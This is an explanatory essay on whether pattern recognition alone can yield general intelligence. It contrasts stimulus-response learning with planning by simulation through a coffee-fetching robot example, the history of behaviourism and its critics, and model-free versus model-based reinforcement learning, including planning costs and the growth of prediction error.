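# Is pattern recognition enough for general intelligence? Stimulus-response learning and planning by simulation

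## The argument and the terms it uses

Pattern recognition here means learning from examples to map an input directly to a label, a prediction or an evaluation. Psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have long asked whether it could be enough for general intelligence. A common argument that it is not enough is that a system that only maps familiar situations to learned responses will fail when its situation or goal is new, so a capable agent must also simulate possible courses of action in a model of the world before it acts. People who make this argument often add that behaviourism failed as an account of human beings for the same reason. This school of psychology explained behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement, without inner representations.

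One example is the puzzle of cutting a hole in a sheet of paper large enough for an adult to climb through. According to Texas State University, which presents the puzzle as a trick for an audience, most volunteers just cut out the middle and get a hole slightly smaller than the paper. The solution is to fold the sheet in half lengthwise, cut into it from alternate sides, stopping short of the far edge each time, and then slit the fold everywhere except at the first and last loops. In *climb through a hole in a sheet of paper*, an activity from the Australian science agency CSIRO, the cuts are 1 cm apart, which turns an A4 sheet into a loop more than five metres round. Cuts 5 mm apart roughly double that length.

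Someone who has never seen the puzzle has no habit that produces the zigzag cut. But they can imagine a cut, work out what the paper would do, find the hole too small and imagine another. Along the way, they may notice that the length of the edge matters and the amount of paper removed doesn't, and start looking for cuts that make a longer edge.

The example is a slightly ambiguous illustration, because whether a solver has a stored response depends on their past. The Public Paperfolding History Project records a French book of parlour games from 1827 in which a playing card is made into a chain long enough for two people to climb into the middle and kiss. A reader of that book could do the trick from memory. A patient person with a stack of paper could also find the answer by cutting through trial and error, without much simulation.

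### A robot that fetches coffee

To define the terms, suppose a robot works in a building with a hall and two corridors. From the hall it can turn left into the west corridor or right into the east corridor. The west corridor has a kitchen on the left and a store room on the right; the east corridor has a print room on the left and a workshop on the right. Every morning for months, the owner has wanted coffee from the kitchen and has given the robot a reward, which for a machine is a number, whenever it brought some.

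*Stimulus-response learning* is learning which action to take in a situation from the rewards that actions earned there before. Marvin Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), gives a very simple version. Let p be the probability that the robot turns left in the hall. After each left turn that earns a reward, p becomes qp + (1 − q), where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If q is 0.9 and p starts at 0.5, one reward raises p to 0.55 and ten rewards raise it to about 0.83. The formula takes account of the turn and the reward, but not the west corridor or anything else the turn leads to.

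The robot ends up with a *policy*, which is the rule, learned or fixed, that an agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. The robot's policy is to go left in the hall and left again in the corridor. A fixed policy can look clever until its stimulus turns up in the wrong place. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, describes an experiment with beavers, which cannot bear the sound of running water. When the experimenter played recordings of that sound, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

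A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or an action. For the robot, the west corridor might be worth 1 and the east corridor 0, so it can choose which way to turn by comparing two stored numbers. If it has learned from many earlier images to estimate those numbers from a camera image, it is doing pattern recognition.

A *world model* is anything in an agent that predicts which state will follow a given action in a given state. The robot's world model could be a list of six entries: left from the hall leads to the west corridor, right from the hall leads to the east corridor, and so on for the four rooms. The list doesn't include rewards.

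The idea is older than the computers that now use it. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the example of Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea. It combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the tide does, and Craik considered it a model because of that shared structure. A model saves effort because an engineer can try out alternative bridges in the head or on paper instead of building each one and sending a train over it. Craik hypothesized that brains do the same, and that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. Craik also cautioned that a model is bound to break down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, a point that defenders of the argument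 sometimes omit.

*Planning by simulation* means using a world model to predict the outcomes of candidate action sequences, then choosing an action by comparing those outcomes. When the owner asks for a screwdriver, which is in the workshop, the robot's stored values still favour the kitchen. But while standing in the hall, the robot can use the six entries in its world model to simulate all four two-step sequences, find that going right twice ends in the workshop, and set off. The planner's goals provide the standard for comparing outcomes.

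James Albus drew the same boundary in *Mechanisms of Planning and Problem Solving in the Brain* (1979), where planning means positing hypothetical situations and evaluating the imagined results before any overt action. When the robot tries one door and then the next, it is also searching, but by moving rather than by imagining the results. Albus also distinguished learning from planning because nearly every species changes its responses with experience, while very few evaluate imagined futures.

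*Search* is the procedure that decides which candidate sequences to play out, and how far. Researchers call an agent *model-free* when it chooses from stored values or a stored policy, and *model-based* when it chooses by using a world model.

### Four premises

The argument then runs as follows.

1. A stimulus-response learner stores what worked before.
2. General intelligence means acting well towards new goals in new situations, and that requires knowing what actions lead to.
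3. An agent must use that knowledge by playing out sequences of actions at the time it chooses.
4. Blind search through the possible sequences is unaffordable, so learned recognition must guide it.

The significance of the claim about storage depends on how widely a stored response can apply beyond the situation in which it was learned. Minsky wrote that simple learning systems are "useful only in recurrent situations" and cannot cope with real novelty. He then proposed pattern recognition as a remedy. If a machine can classify a new situation as one of a known kind, it can reuse the old response, so a robot that has learned to find the kitchen in one building may find it in another that looks similar. A stimulus-response learner can therefore handle more than exact repeats, but only situations that resemble earlier ones in ways it can recognize. For a large network, nobody can tell in advance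 how wide that range of situations is.

*Building machines that learn and think like people* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known modern case for the premise about new goals. It contrasts an approach to intelligence based on statistical pattern recognition, which puts prediction first, with one based on model building, in which a learner builds a model of the world and uses it to explain, imagine and plan. One of its test cases is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player hops across moving ice floes to build an igloo. A deep Q-network, a model-free program from 2015 that learned the value of each action from the pixels and the score, practised for about 924 hours. It reached less than a tenth of the score of a professional player who had practised for about two hours. A later variant eventually reached 172 per cent of the professional's score, though after 200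 hours it had reached only about 44 per cent.

The central problem is adapting to a new goal, since engineering might fix slow learning. Lake and colleagues imagine asking the player to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend only narrowly so as not to embarrass them. The ice floes behave exactly as before, and only what counts as doing well has changed. A person, they argue, can switch with little or no practice, while the network needs retraining because its stored values are estimates of one particular score. They did not run this as an experiment, and the claim about people is a conjecture, though a very plausible one. The example shows why it might be useful for an agent to store what leads to what separately from what is good.

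The premise about playing out sequences is the most open to challenge, because an agent could know what its actions lead to without simulating them at the moment of choice. In the 2016 preprint of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, the same researchers write that it is "hard to imagine" how a player could switch goals without combining a model of the game with the new goal and planning on the spot. This argument depends on the lack of an alternative, but the preprint itself describes part of one. A model-based system can generate simulated practice for a model-free system, perhaps during sleep or rest, until the plans have turned into stored values. *Amortised planning* trains a network to output in one step what a search would have found, so that the agent can act without searching.

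The robot could spend its nights simulating trips to every room. When it heard "screwdriver" in the morning, it would go straight to the workshop without simulating anything, having already used its world model overnight. In a building with four rooms, this rehearsal covers every request the owner could make. Outside such a building, goals and situations never run out, so the question is how much an agent can cover by rehearsal and whatever generalisation its recognition provides. The definitions don't settle whether what this leaves uncovered is large and important, as a defender of the premise has to argue, or shrinks towards nothing as training grows, as a critic has to argue.

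Minsky calculated that a search twenty steps deep, with ten choices at each step, might involve 10²⁰ trials. Four intermediate goals would divide the path into five stretches of four steps. Each stretch would take 10⁴ trials, for a total of 5 × 10⁴, because the trials for separate stretches are added, not multiplied. A full search in chess would take around 10¹²⁰ trials, and Minsky thought no improvement in hardware could ever make that possible.

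But a planner needs something to propose good intermediate goals and good methods for reaching them. Minsky divided the problems of the field into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Pattern recognition, learning and planning serve largely to reduce the search. Recognition restricts each method to the problems it suits, and learning uses earlier experience to guide the search. In one of Minsky's designs, the machine classifies its problem and then looks up which methods tend to work on problems of that class. Minsky remarked that this step, seen from outside, is "a sort of stimulus-response" activity. A planner of this kind therefore contains a stimulus-response component, and without it the search would take too long to be practical.

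### The analogy with behaviourism

Defenders of the argument often cite the history of psychology. Behaviourists hoped to explain all behaviour by showing how reward strengthens the responses it follows. Most psychologists abandoned this programme after experiments found behaviour that seemed to require an inner representation of the world. Defenders infer that a machine that learns only by strengthening rewarded responses ought to fail at the kinds of behaviour that behaviourists could not explain.

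*Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, an online essay, makes the comparison bluntly. Its example is a student in a library who works out which rule an equation requires without having stumbled on that exact solution before and been rewarded for it. The essay also argues that behaviourists kept adding mechanisms to their theory until the additions provided all the explanation. A reader replied that reinforcement learning in computing had long since moved away from its origins in psychology. An algorithm can choose actions by predicting future reward, and it can make that prediction by any method, over any length of time.

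The reply shows that "reinforcement learning" can mean either the old mechanism, in which reward strengthens a response, or the general problem of acting to obtain reward, which a model-based planner may solve very well. The analogy applies only to machines confined to the old mechanism. Even for those machines it gives limited support, because behaviourism was a theory of how people and animals actually work, whereas the four premises concern what any generally intelligent agent would have to do.

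### What "alone" rules out

An agent learns its world model by pattern recognition, which is the point both sides most often miss. The model maps the present state and an action to a predicted next state, and a network can learn this mapping from examples, just as it learns to label photographs.

In 1961, Minsky described a machine with the essentials of planning by simulation. It has two learned parts. One part, U, learns which signals tend to go with reward and uses them to rate situations as good or bad. The other part, P, takes a description of a situation and an action and predicts the likely result; the machine reinforces P whenever the actual outcome resembles the prediction. Since U can rate imaginary situations as well as real ones, the machine can pass P's predictions to U and compare actions that it has not taken. It can also look several steps ahead by feeding P's output back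 into P. Each part is a pattern recogniser, and the machine can plan because of how the two are connected.

The two sides can agree that pattern recognition is indispensable, and even that every component of an intelligent machine might be a product of it. They disagree about what the agent has to do with a prediction. In the sentence "pattern recognition alone cannot produce general intelligence", the word "alone" limits the claim to systems in which recognition leads straight to action. The claim doesn't exclude neural networks, which Lake and colleagues explicitly say are compatible with model building. An impressive network therefore doesn't by itself refute the argument, since it may be simulating consequences internally. A network's failure on a new task doesn't confirm the argument either, since the cause could as easily be a poor world model as the lack of one.

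The line between the two kinds of agent is also less sharp than it is in the definitions. Dennett calls animals that try actions out in the world and repeat the ones that are rewarded "Skinnerian creatures", after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. "Popperian creatures", after the philosopher Karl Popper, first try their actions in an inner environment, which must contain a good deal of information about the outer one for its selections to be useful. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), Dennett writes that there are creatures in between, and that the reinforcement mechanisms neuroscientists have found could be intermediate stages on a gradual path from one to the other. The robot can also fall in between. In the hall, it might consult its list just once, to see that left leads to the west corridor and right to the east, and then choose between the corridors by their stored values.

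## Behaviourism and the experiments it could not explain

Behaviourism was both a rule of method and a theory of learning, and an experiment could refute only the theory. Under the rule, psychologists were to study what people and animals do and leave aside what people report about their own minds. According to the theory, behaviour consists of links between stimuli and responses, and reward strengthens those links. Edward Tolman accepted the rule but rejected the theory, and his experiments with rats provided strong evidence against it.

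### What the behaviourists claimed

In 1898 Edward Thorndike described experiments on cats shut in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever. Over many trials the cats gradually escaped faster. Thorndike took the gradual improvement as evidence that they had not worked out how the latch operated. According to his *law of effect*, a response followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation in which the animal made it. Minsky's formula for the coffee robot, in which each reward slightly raises the probability of a left turn, is a mathematical version of this law.

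Behaviourism took its method from John B. Watson, who argued in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913) that psychology needs introspection as little as chemistry and physics do. When physicists get different results, they check their apparatus for faults, but psychologists who disagreed about the contents of consciousness could only accuse each other of observing badly. Watson thought a finished psychology would make it possible to predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response.

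Watson admitted that the methods of the day could not yet deal with imagination or reasoning. But in a long footnote to the paper, he guessed that thinking consists of faint muscle movements, mostly in the larynx, with the sensation from each movement setting off the next. On this view there are no "centrally initiated processes". This theory of how thought works doesn't follow from the rule about what to observe. Watson gave reward little place in learning, which he explained mainly by how often and how recently a response had occurred.

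Clark Hull had the most ambitious theory. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, he and Kenneth Spence wanted to calculate the exact probability of each response on each trial. They used "intervening variables", which are quantities inside the animal that nobody observes directly but that the experimenter ties to something observable. Habit strength depends on how many times reward has followed the response, and drive depends on how long the animal has gone without food. In Hull's 1943 theory, the tendency to respond is habit strength multiplied by drive. None of his intervening variables represented the layout of a maze.

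B. F. Skinner wanted to do without such quantities. A rat in Skinner's box presses a bar, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more often. If pellets drop only when a light is on, the rat comes to press only then. Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) extended this analysis to human speech. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), the linguist Noam Chomsky summarised the book as claiming that present stimuli and past reinforcement explain nearly everything about what a person says, and that the speaker's own contribution is "quite trivial and elementary".

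Because of these differences, a result that refutes Watson's chain of muscle movements may not refute Hull's equations. Abramson (2013), in *Problems of Teaching the Behaviorist Perspective in the Cognitive Revolution*, complains that introductory textbooks present only the most extreme behaviourist positions and leave out the neobehaviourists, who included Hull and Tolman.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

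In 1929, Hugh Blodgett published the first well-known experiment on what psychologists now call *latent learning*. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six choice points. One group found food at the end from the first day, a second group from the seventh day, and a smaller third group from the third day. On days when the maze had no food, the rats ate later in their home cages. Their errors hardly fell during this period, but dropped steeply the day after they first found food in the maze.

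Tolman and Charles Honzik ran a larger version in 1930, with fourteen choice points. One group of rats always found food in the goal box, one never did, and one found it only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook summary of the data, reports that the rats that never found food improved only slightly over 17 days, while the errors of those that always found it fell steadily. The third group made about seven errors on day 11, when they first reached food, and about three on day 12. From then on, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, they did as well as the rats that always found food.

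The law of effect doesn't predict such a sudden change. Only one meal separates day 11 from day 12, and the rats had gone into several dead ends on the way to it, so the reward followed wrong turns as well as right ones.

Even if the reward somehow strengthened only the right turns, no single learning rate would fit both groups of rats. Suppose a rat turns correctly half the time at each of fourteen choice points, which gives seven errors, and learns by Minsky's formula with q at 0.9. One reward raises the probability of a correct turn from 0.5 to 0.55 and lowers the expected errors from 7 to 6.3. Getting down to three errors takes eight rewards. A much faster learner, with q at about 0.43, could do it in one. But at that rate, the rats that found food from the start would have made less than one error after three meals, when they actually improved over many days.

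Tolman argued that the rats had learned the layout during the first ten days but had no reason to use it until there was food. Ormrod (2008) concludes from the experiment that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists had supposed, and that an animal can learn without changing its behaviour.

Behaviourists replied that the unfed rats had still been rewarded. The experimenter lifted each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, which a hungry rat may well have welcomed. The slight improvement in the rats that never found food suggests that something was rewarding them. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory textbooks, says one of their persistent errors is the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. The review is right, because an experimenter can't remove everything a rat might find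 rewarding.

Other explanations needed neither a reward nor a map. Jonson (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, tested one of them in three experiments. A rat might tire of the dead ends and start to avoid them. It would also get more practice on the true path than on any wrong turn, because every complete run includes the whole true path.

However, rats can learn a maze's layout without being lifted out at the end. In 1949 John Seward let rats explore a maze with one white arm and one black arm for half an hour. The maze contained no food, and he did not remove the rats when they reached the end of an arm. When he then put food in one arm, these rats learned to go there much faster than rats that had never explored the maze.

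Some theorists proposed that exploring satisfies a drive of its own. Chomsky objected that the only evidence for this drive was the learning it was supposed to explain. That is a little unfair, since his own survey of the literature includes monkeys that kept working at a discrimination task when the only reward was 30 seconds of looking out of a window. Curiosity does seem to be a real motive, but it is a poor defence of the law of effect, because it would reward a rat for entering a dead end as much as for taking the correct path. It could explain why the rat learned something about the maze, but not why the rat made the right turns once there was food.

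Hull's later theory better explains the sudden improvement on day 12. The 1952 version also multiplies the tendency to respond by incentive, which depends on the size of the reward and can change after very few trials. Suppose small unnoticed rewards have given the correct turn a habit strength of 3 and the wrong turn a strength of 2. Hull assumed that these tendencies fluctuate at random, so a gap of 1 may make little difference to what the rat does. If food multiplies both by 5, the gap grows to 5 and the rat nearly always makes the correct turn. The theory does little to explain the behaviour of Seward's rats, though, because multiplying two equal habits leaves them equal.

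Hull had another device for cases like that, the *anticipatory goal response*. A rat that has eaten in the white arm will start to salivate or chew slightly when it sees white walls. These small movements produce sensations, which can act as stimuli and become linked to the response of going on into the white arm. In this way the future meal influences the present choice through ordinary stimulus-response links.

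Hull's ingenious reply accounts for many of the results that seemed to need an expectation of food. But a small internal event that occurs because food lies ahead, and that steers the animal towards the food, is very close to an expectation of food. Hull could claim to have avoided one only if the event was an actual movement of the mouth or glands. In 1967 Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon reviewed attempts to record such movements and found no dependable relation between them and the actions they were supposed to cause. Theorists could keep the mechanism by moving it into the brain, but then it was no longer a response in any ordinary sense.

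### Cognitive maps and the shortcut maze

In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman compared the stimulus-response view of the brain with his own. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the stimulus-response view as a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones. Tolman thought the brain was more like a map room, where incoming information goes into a rough map of the environment that determines what the animal does.

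The best-known evidence came from an experiment that Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish had published two years earlier. Rats learned to cross a circular table, enter an alley on the far side and follow it round several bends to a box of food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. According to WVAS (2013), if the rats had only learned which responses led to food, they should have taken path 9 or 10, which were closest to the old alley. If they knew where the food was, they should have taken something like path 6, which pointed towards it.

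WVAS overstates the result when it reports that the rats did exactly that. About 36 per cent chose path 6, far more than the one in eighteen expected by chance and far more than chose the paths beside the old alley, but most of the rats took other paths. There was also a lamp near the food box during both training and testing, so a rat that had learned to associate the lamp with food could have headed for the light without any map.

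Later attempts to repeat Tolman's result have had little success. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* notes that psychology textbooks leave out the follow-up studies, so students take the original result as settled. Roddy Grieves and Paul Dudchenko found in 2013 that rats mostly failed to take a shortcut to food unless they had already been along it. In 1996 Andrew Bennett argued that no experiment on animals had ruled out three simpler explanations: the shortcut may not be new to the animal, the animal may be tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, or it may recognise a familiar landmark from a new angle and walk towards it.

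Bennett counted an animal as having a cognitive map only if it could work out new shortcuts from its memory of landmarks, which is a demanding definition. The running record is an inner representation by almost any definition, since it stands for the direction of a place the animal can't see. The objections therefore weaken the case for a map in Tolman's sense more than they weaken the case against the switchboard. Recordings of brain activity have since provided much better evidence for maps than the shortcut maze did.

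Tolman continued to use behaviourist methods. According to a former student quoted in *Place vs. Response Learning*, he said in one lecture that an "O" for "organism" belonged between the S and the R. But his evidence for what happened inside the organism was still where the rat ran and how many errors it made. In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore (2025) argues that the 1948 paper is commonly read as Tolman's renunciation of behaviourism and the start of cognitive psychology, and that this reading badly distorts it.

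### Lashley on fast sequences

Karl Lashley, who had worked with Watson early in his career, attacked the idea that the sensation of each movement triggers the next movement. *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951) argues that such a chain would be too slow. A pianist's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second in a passage where the order keeps changing. That leaves about 60 milliseconds between strokes, which is too short for the sensation of one stroke to reach the brain and set off the next. Lashley had also studied a patient who had lost the feeling in one leg to a gunshot wound but could still move the leg accurately.

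A defender of chains can answer both points by placing the chain inside the brain, so that the command for one stroke directly triggers the next command. Lashley's other evidence also counts against these internal chains. The same few sounds occur in different orders in different words, and many different words can follow the same word. If each element triggers whatever has most often followed it, a speaker who has just made the sound "r" has no way to select the right next sound.

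Mistakes reveal even more about how people order their actions. A typist who means to write "look" may double the wrong letter and write "lokk", so the instruction to double a letter must have been separate from the letter itself. In a spoonerism such as "our queer old dean" for "our dear old queen", a sound from the end of the phrase turns up near the beginning, so the end must already have been active in some form when the speaker began. Lashley concluded that the order of a sentence is, in a phrase Chomsky quotes, "a generalized pattern imposed on the specific acts as they occur".

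In 1969 Wayne Wickelgren proposed an associationist answer to the problem of repeated elements. He treated the units in the chain as sounds in context, so that an "r" between two particular neighbours is a different unit from an "r" between two others. This makes each unit's successor much more definite. But a language with 40 sounds would have up to 64,000 such units, most of which an ordinary listener could not tell apart. A separate mechanism also has to activate the right set of units before the word begins, which means the chain is carrying out a plan that something else has prepared.

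Lashley's plans differ from planning by simulation. A pianist who has practised a piece for a year has a stored programme for playing it and may play it without considering alternatives. Lashley's argument shows that behaviour can have a hierarchical structure that simple chains lack, but it does not explain how the brain chose that structure.

### Chomsky's review of Skinner

Chomsky's main complaint about *Verbal Behavior* is that its technical terms have a definite meaning only in the laboratory. A light in a box is a stimulus because the experimenter can turn it on and watch what happens. But Skinner also said that a painting's subtle properties can control the response "Dutch". Chomsky pointed out that a person looking at the same painting might instead say that it clashes with the wallpaper or hangs too low, or ask whether you remember last summer's camping trip. In each case Skinner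 could name some property of the situation that controlled the remark, but only after hearing it, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

The word "reinforcement" has the same problem. Skinner wrote that artists are reinforced by the effects their work has on other people, and that a writer may be reinforced by readers centuries later. A reward that comes after the writer is dead can't strengthen any of the writer's responses. Chomsky suggested that in passages like these "X is reinforced by Y" just means that X wants Y or hopes for it. Skinner's terms therefore cover almost none of what people say unless we take them loosely, and then they just rename the ordinary mental vocabulary that behaviourists had hoped to replace.

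In the review, Chomsky also points out that newspaper readers constantly understand new sentences that don't resemble earlier ones in any simple physical way. A behaviourist who says that readers generalise from familiar sentences must also explain which sentences count as similar, or the claim only names the ability. "Struggling artists can be a nuisance" and "marking papers can be a nuisance" fit the same frame of words, but when "can be" is replaced with "is" or "are", the first needs "are" and the second needs "is". Speakers are sensitive to a structure that isn't visible in the order of the words, and Chomsky inferred that they have somehow internalised a grammar, a system of rules that generates the sentences of the language.

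Skinner never answered Chomsky's review. In a preface to its 1967 reprint, Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer its criticisms. Kenneth MacCorquodale published a reply in 1970. Skinner later admitted that he had probably shirked a responsibility and said he was glad someone else had taken it on (quoted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior* page).

MacCorquodale argued that Chomsky had mixed Skinner's views with those of other behaviourists. This is partly true. Chomsky spends several pages of his review on whether learning requires the reduction of a drive such as hunger, though he notes in passing that Skinner rejected that definition of reinforcement. MacCorquodale also read Skinner's book as a hypothesis that principles found in the laboratory would cover speech as well. A hypothesis can be stated before it is proved, so this is a reasonable defence of writing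 the book, but a weaker defence of Skinner's confidence that the basic processes were already fairly well understood.

MacCorquodale replied that the painting is only one of several causes acting together on what a person says. The others include the listener and the preceding conversation, and an experimenter could in principle vary each cause and see what changed. Paul Meehl had made a similar argument in 1950 against the charge that the law of effect is circular. If food strengthens bar-pressing, an experimenter can test whether it also strengthens some other response, and the result could be negative.

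These replies show that the theory could have content, but they don't supply it for ordinary conversation, where the causes include much of the speaker's past and nobody has measured them. MacCorquodale was more convincing when he argued that a rule can describe a sentence without causing anyone to say it. Chomsky accepts something like this, since he writes in the review that a grammar is not in itself an account of what speakers actually do. But Skinner's own account of grammar relied on *autoclitics*, which respond to the speaker's other responses, many of them silent, and put them in order. To produce "is" after "marking papers", an autoclitic has to respond to the grammatical structure of the phrase. The behaviourist then needs an inner representation of that structure, or at least something that does the same job.

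### From a map to a choice

In most of these disputes, behaviourists could meet the objection by adding unobserved elements to their theory, such as rewards too slight to notice, chewing movements too small to see, thousands of context-dependent sounds, and silent responses to silent responses. This was legitimate, since physicists also posit things they can't see. But the explanations relied more and more on these additions, and several of them carried information about things that were absent or still to come. The simple theory, in which reward strengthens links from present stimuli to responses and nothing else happens, can't account for latent learning or the structure of speech.

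Showing that an animal represents its surroundings isn't enough for the argument about general intelligence, because the animal could do that without simulating possible actions before it chooses. A rat in the shortcut maze could keep track of the direction of the food and walk that way. A rat in Tolman and Honzik's maze could recognise at each junction which alley leads towards the goal box, without imagining the whole route or comparing it with another. A grammar isn't even a world model in the relevant sense, because it doesn't predict what will happen in the world after someone says a sentence.

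In 1935, the behaviourist Edwin Guthrie complained that Tolman's theory leaves the rat "buried in thought" at the choice point, because it describes what the rat knows but not how that knowledge makes it turn left or right. Planning by simulation is one possible explanation, but the maze experiments did not test it against the alternatives. Later experimenters did so by changing the value of an outcome after training and by recording animals' brain activity as they chose.

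## Two ways to choose an action: stored values and simulated outcomes

Reinforcement learning researchers have two standard answers to Guthrie's complaint. A model-free agent looks up stored values, while a model-based agent uses its world model to simulate outcomes. Experimenters have to change something to tell the two apart, because they may behave identically as long as nothing changes.

### The two formulas

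The best-known model-free method is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989. The agent stores a value Q(s,a) for every action a in every situation s, and corrects it each time it takes that action:

Q(s,a) := Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The sign := means that the result on the right replaces the old value. Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest value it has stored for any action a′ in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square brackets contain the difference between the new estimate of the action's value and the stored value. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference that the agent adds to the stored value at each update.

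This rule can do more than Minsky's formula for the coffee robot, because an action that earns no reward itself still gains value if it leads to a valuable situation. But the agent uses s′ only to correct a stored value and keeps no record of where the action led.

A model-based agent calculates the same quantity from a world model:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)

R(s,a) is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a in situation s, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′. Σ means that the agent multiplies the result for each possible next situation by its probability and adds up the products. To find the values on the right, the agent applies the formula again from each s′, and from the situations after that, until the task ends. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems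 for behavioral control* (2005), describe this as tree search, because the possible futures branch at every step.

### An animal that has just eaten

Suppose a hungry animal stands at a fork. The left path leads to food worth 10 to the animal, and the right path leads to water worth 6. Each trip ends with the food or the water, so there is no next situation to consider. After many trips, the animal has learned both values correctly, and it goes left. Then someone feeds it, which lowers the food's value to 1.

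The stored value of left is still 10. With α at 0.1, each new trip closes a tenth of the gap between the stored value and 1, so the value after n more trips is 1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 6.31 after five trips and 5.78 after six. The model-free animal therefore goes left six more times before it turns to the water, and collects a total of 6 on those trips instead of 36. The model-based animal predicts food on the left and water on the right, compares 1 with 6, and turns right at once. Psychologists call an action a habit if it persists after its outcome has lost its value, and goal-directed if it changes immediately.

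The delay is longer when the reward is further away. If the animal needs two moves to reach the food, the value of the second move must fall before the value of the first can fall. With the same α, and γ at 1, the animal would go left fifteen more times.

A higher learning rate shortens the delay but can't remove it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) stress in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that the difference between the two methods is categorical and not a matter of learning speed. Whatever its settings, the model-free learner generally has to travel from the fork to the changed reward before its choice at the fork can change.

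### A learner that takes hunger into account

The example depends on whether the situation includes hunger. Suppose the learner's input includes whether the animal is hungry, and the animal has made many trips both hungry and fed. The learner then has four stored values: 10 for left and 6 for right when hungry, and 1 for left and 6 for right when fed. After a meal, it looks up the second pair and turns right immediately, without simulating anything. Many current systems work like this. In Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the policy takes the current task and the agent's observations as input, so one network can learn different responses for different tasks.

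The argument for planning must therefore rest on combinations of goal and situation that the learner never trained on. Their number grows quickly. Ten needs, each either pressing or satisfied, make 1,024 conditions, and twenty make more than a million. A building with twenty doors, each open or locked, has more than a million layouts, and the best route may differ between them. A planner only needs to know which doors are open today. Sutton (2001), in *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence*, makes the reuse of knowledge in new combinations a long-term goal of the field. A hungry machine, for example, might combine its ability to recognise a bagel with its knowledge of how to move around, though it acquired neither for that purpose.

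But a learner can sometimes handle a new combination by adding up old values. In Millidge, Song and colleagues' *Reward Bases* (2024), the agent uses model-free learning to learn a separate value function for each kind of reward. It then multiplies each value by the current strength of the matching need and adds the results. At the fork, a meal cuts the weight on food from 1 to 0.1, so left is now worth 1 while right is still worth 6, and the animal turns right at once. With this method, twenty value functions would cover all million conditions.

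Millidge and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which rats learned that one lever was paired with sugary juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. When the experimenters put the rats into a state that mimicked salt deprivation, which they had never experienced, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. Ordinary model-free learning can't explain this, but an agent with a separate value for salt only has to change a weight. So an instant response to a new need doesn't prove that the animal simulated the outcome.

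The method works only if the new goal is a weighted sum of rewards the agent has already learned about. It would fail if the robot's owner wanted coffee and milk together but had no use for either alone. It also doesn't help when someone locks a door on the robot's usual route. These changes make a much stronger case for a world model than a change in how much each reward is worth.

### What planning costs

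The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, as in Minsky's figures. With b options at each of d steps, there are bᵈ sequences, so three options over ten steps give 59,049. If outcomes are uncertain and each of the three actions can turn out in two ways, ten steps have more than 60 million possible futures.

A planner can avoid much of this work when many sequences lead to the same place. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) uses a maze on a grid of 6 by 9 squares, with four possible moves from each. There are over a million sequences of ten moves, but at most 54 squares where they can end. *Dynamic programming* calculates the value of each square from the values of its neighbours and repeats this until the values stop changing. One pass takes at most 216 calculations, and the method never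 considers a whole sequence. However, it only works if there are few enough situations to go through. If each of twenty objects in a kitchen can be in any of ten places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements, which is far too many.

The other drawback of simulation is that errors build up, because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. *SkyJEPA* (2026), which trains a model for flying small drones, describes how the model starts every step from a state that its earlier errors have already shifted away from the true one.

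The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for how large the total prediction error can get. Let ε be the largest error in one step, H the number of steps, and L the factor by which a small difference between two states can grow in one step. The total error can grow roughly like εLᴴ/(L − 1). Suppose a model of a rolling ball is wrong by up to 1 cm per step and L is 1.2. The prediction could be off by roughly 30 cm after ten steps and 12 m after thirty. If L is less than 1, as it might be for a ball settling into a bowl, old errors shrink and the total stays small.

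Tests of trained models show both patterns. *SmallWorlds* (2025) found that the MoSim model predicted well over short periods, but its error then grew exponentially. The errors of three other models grew much less. In a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

Model errors are also likely to hurt a planner more than a passive forecaster. A planner picks the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome, and a sequence can look best because the model is too optimistic about it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this *model exploitation* and warns that it can get worse the more an agent plans with a flawed model.

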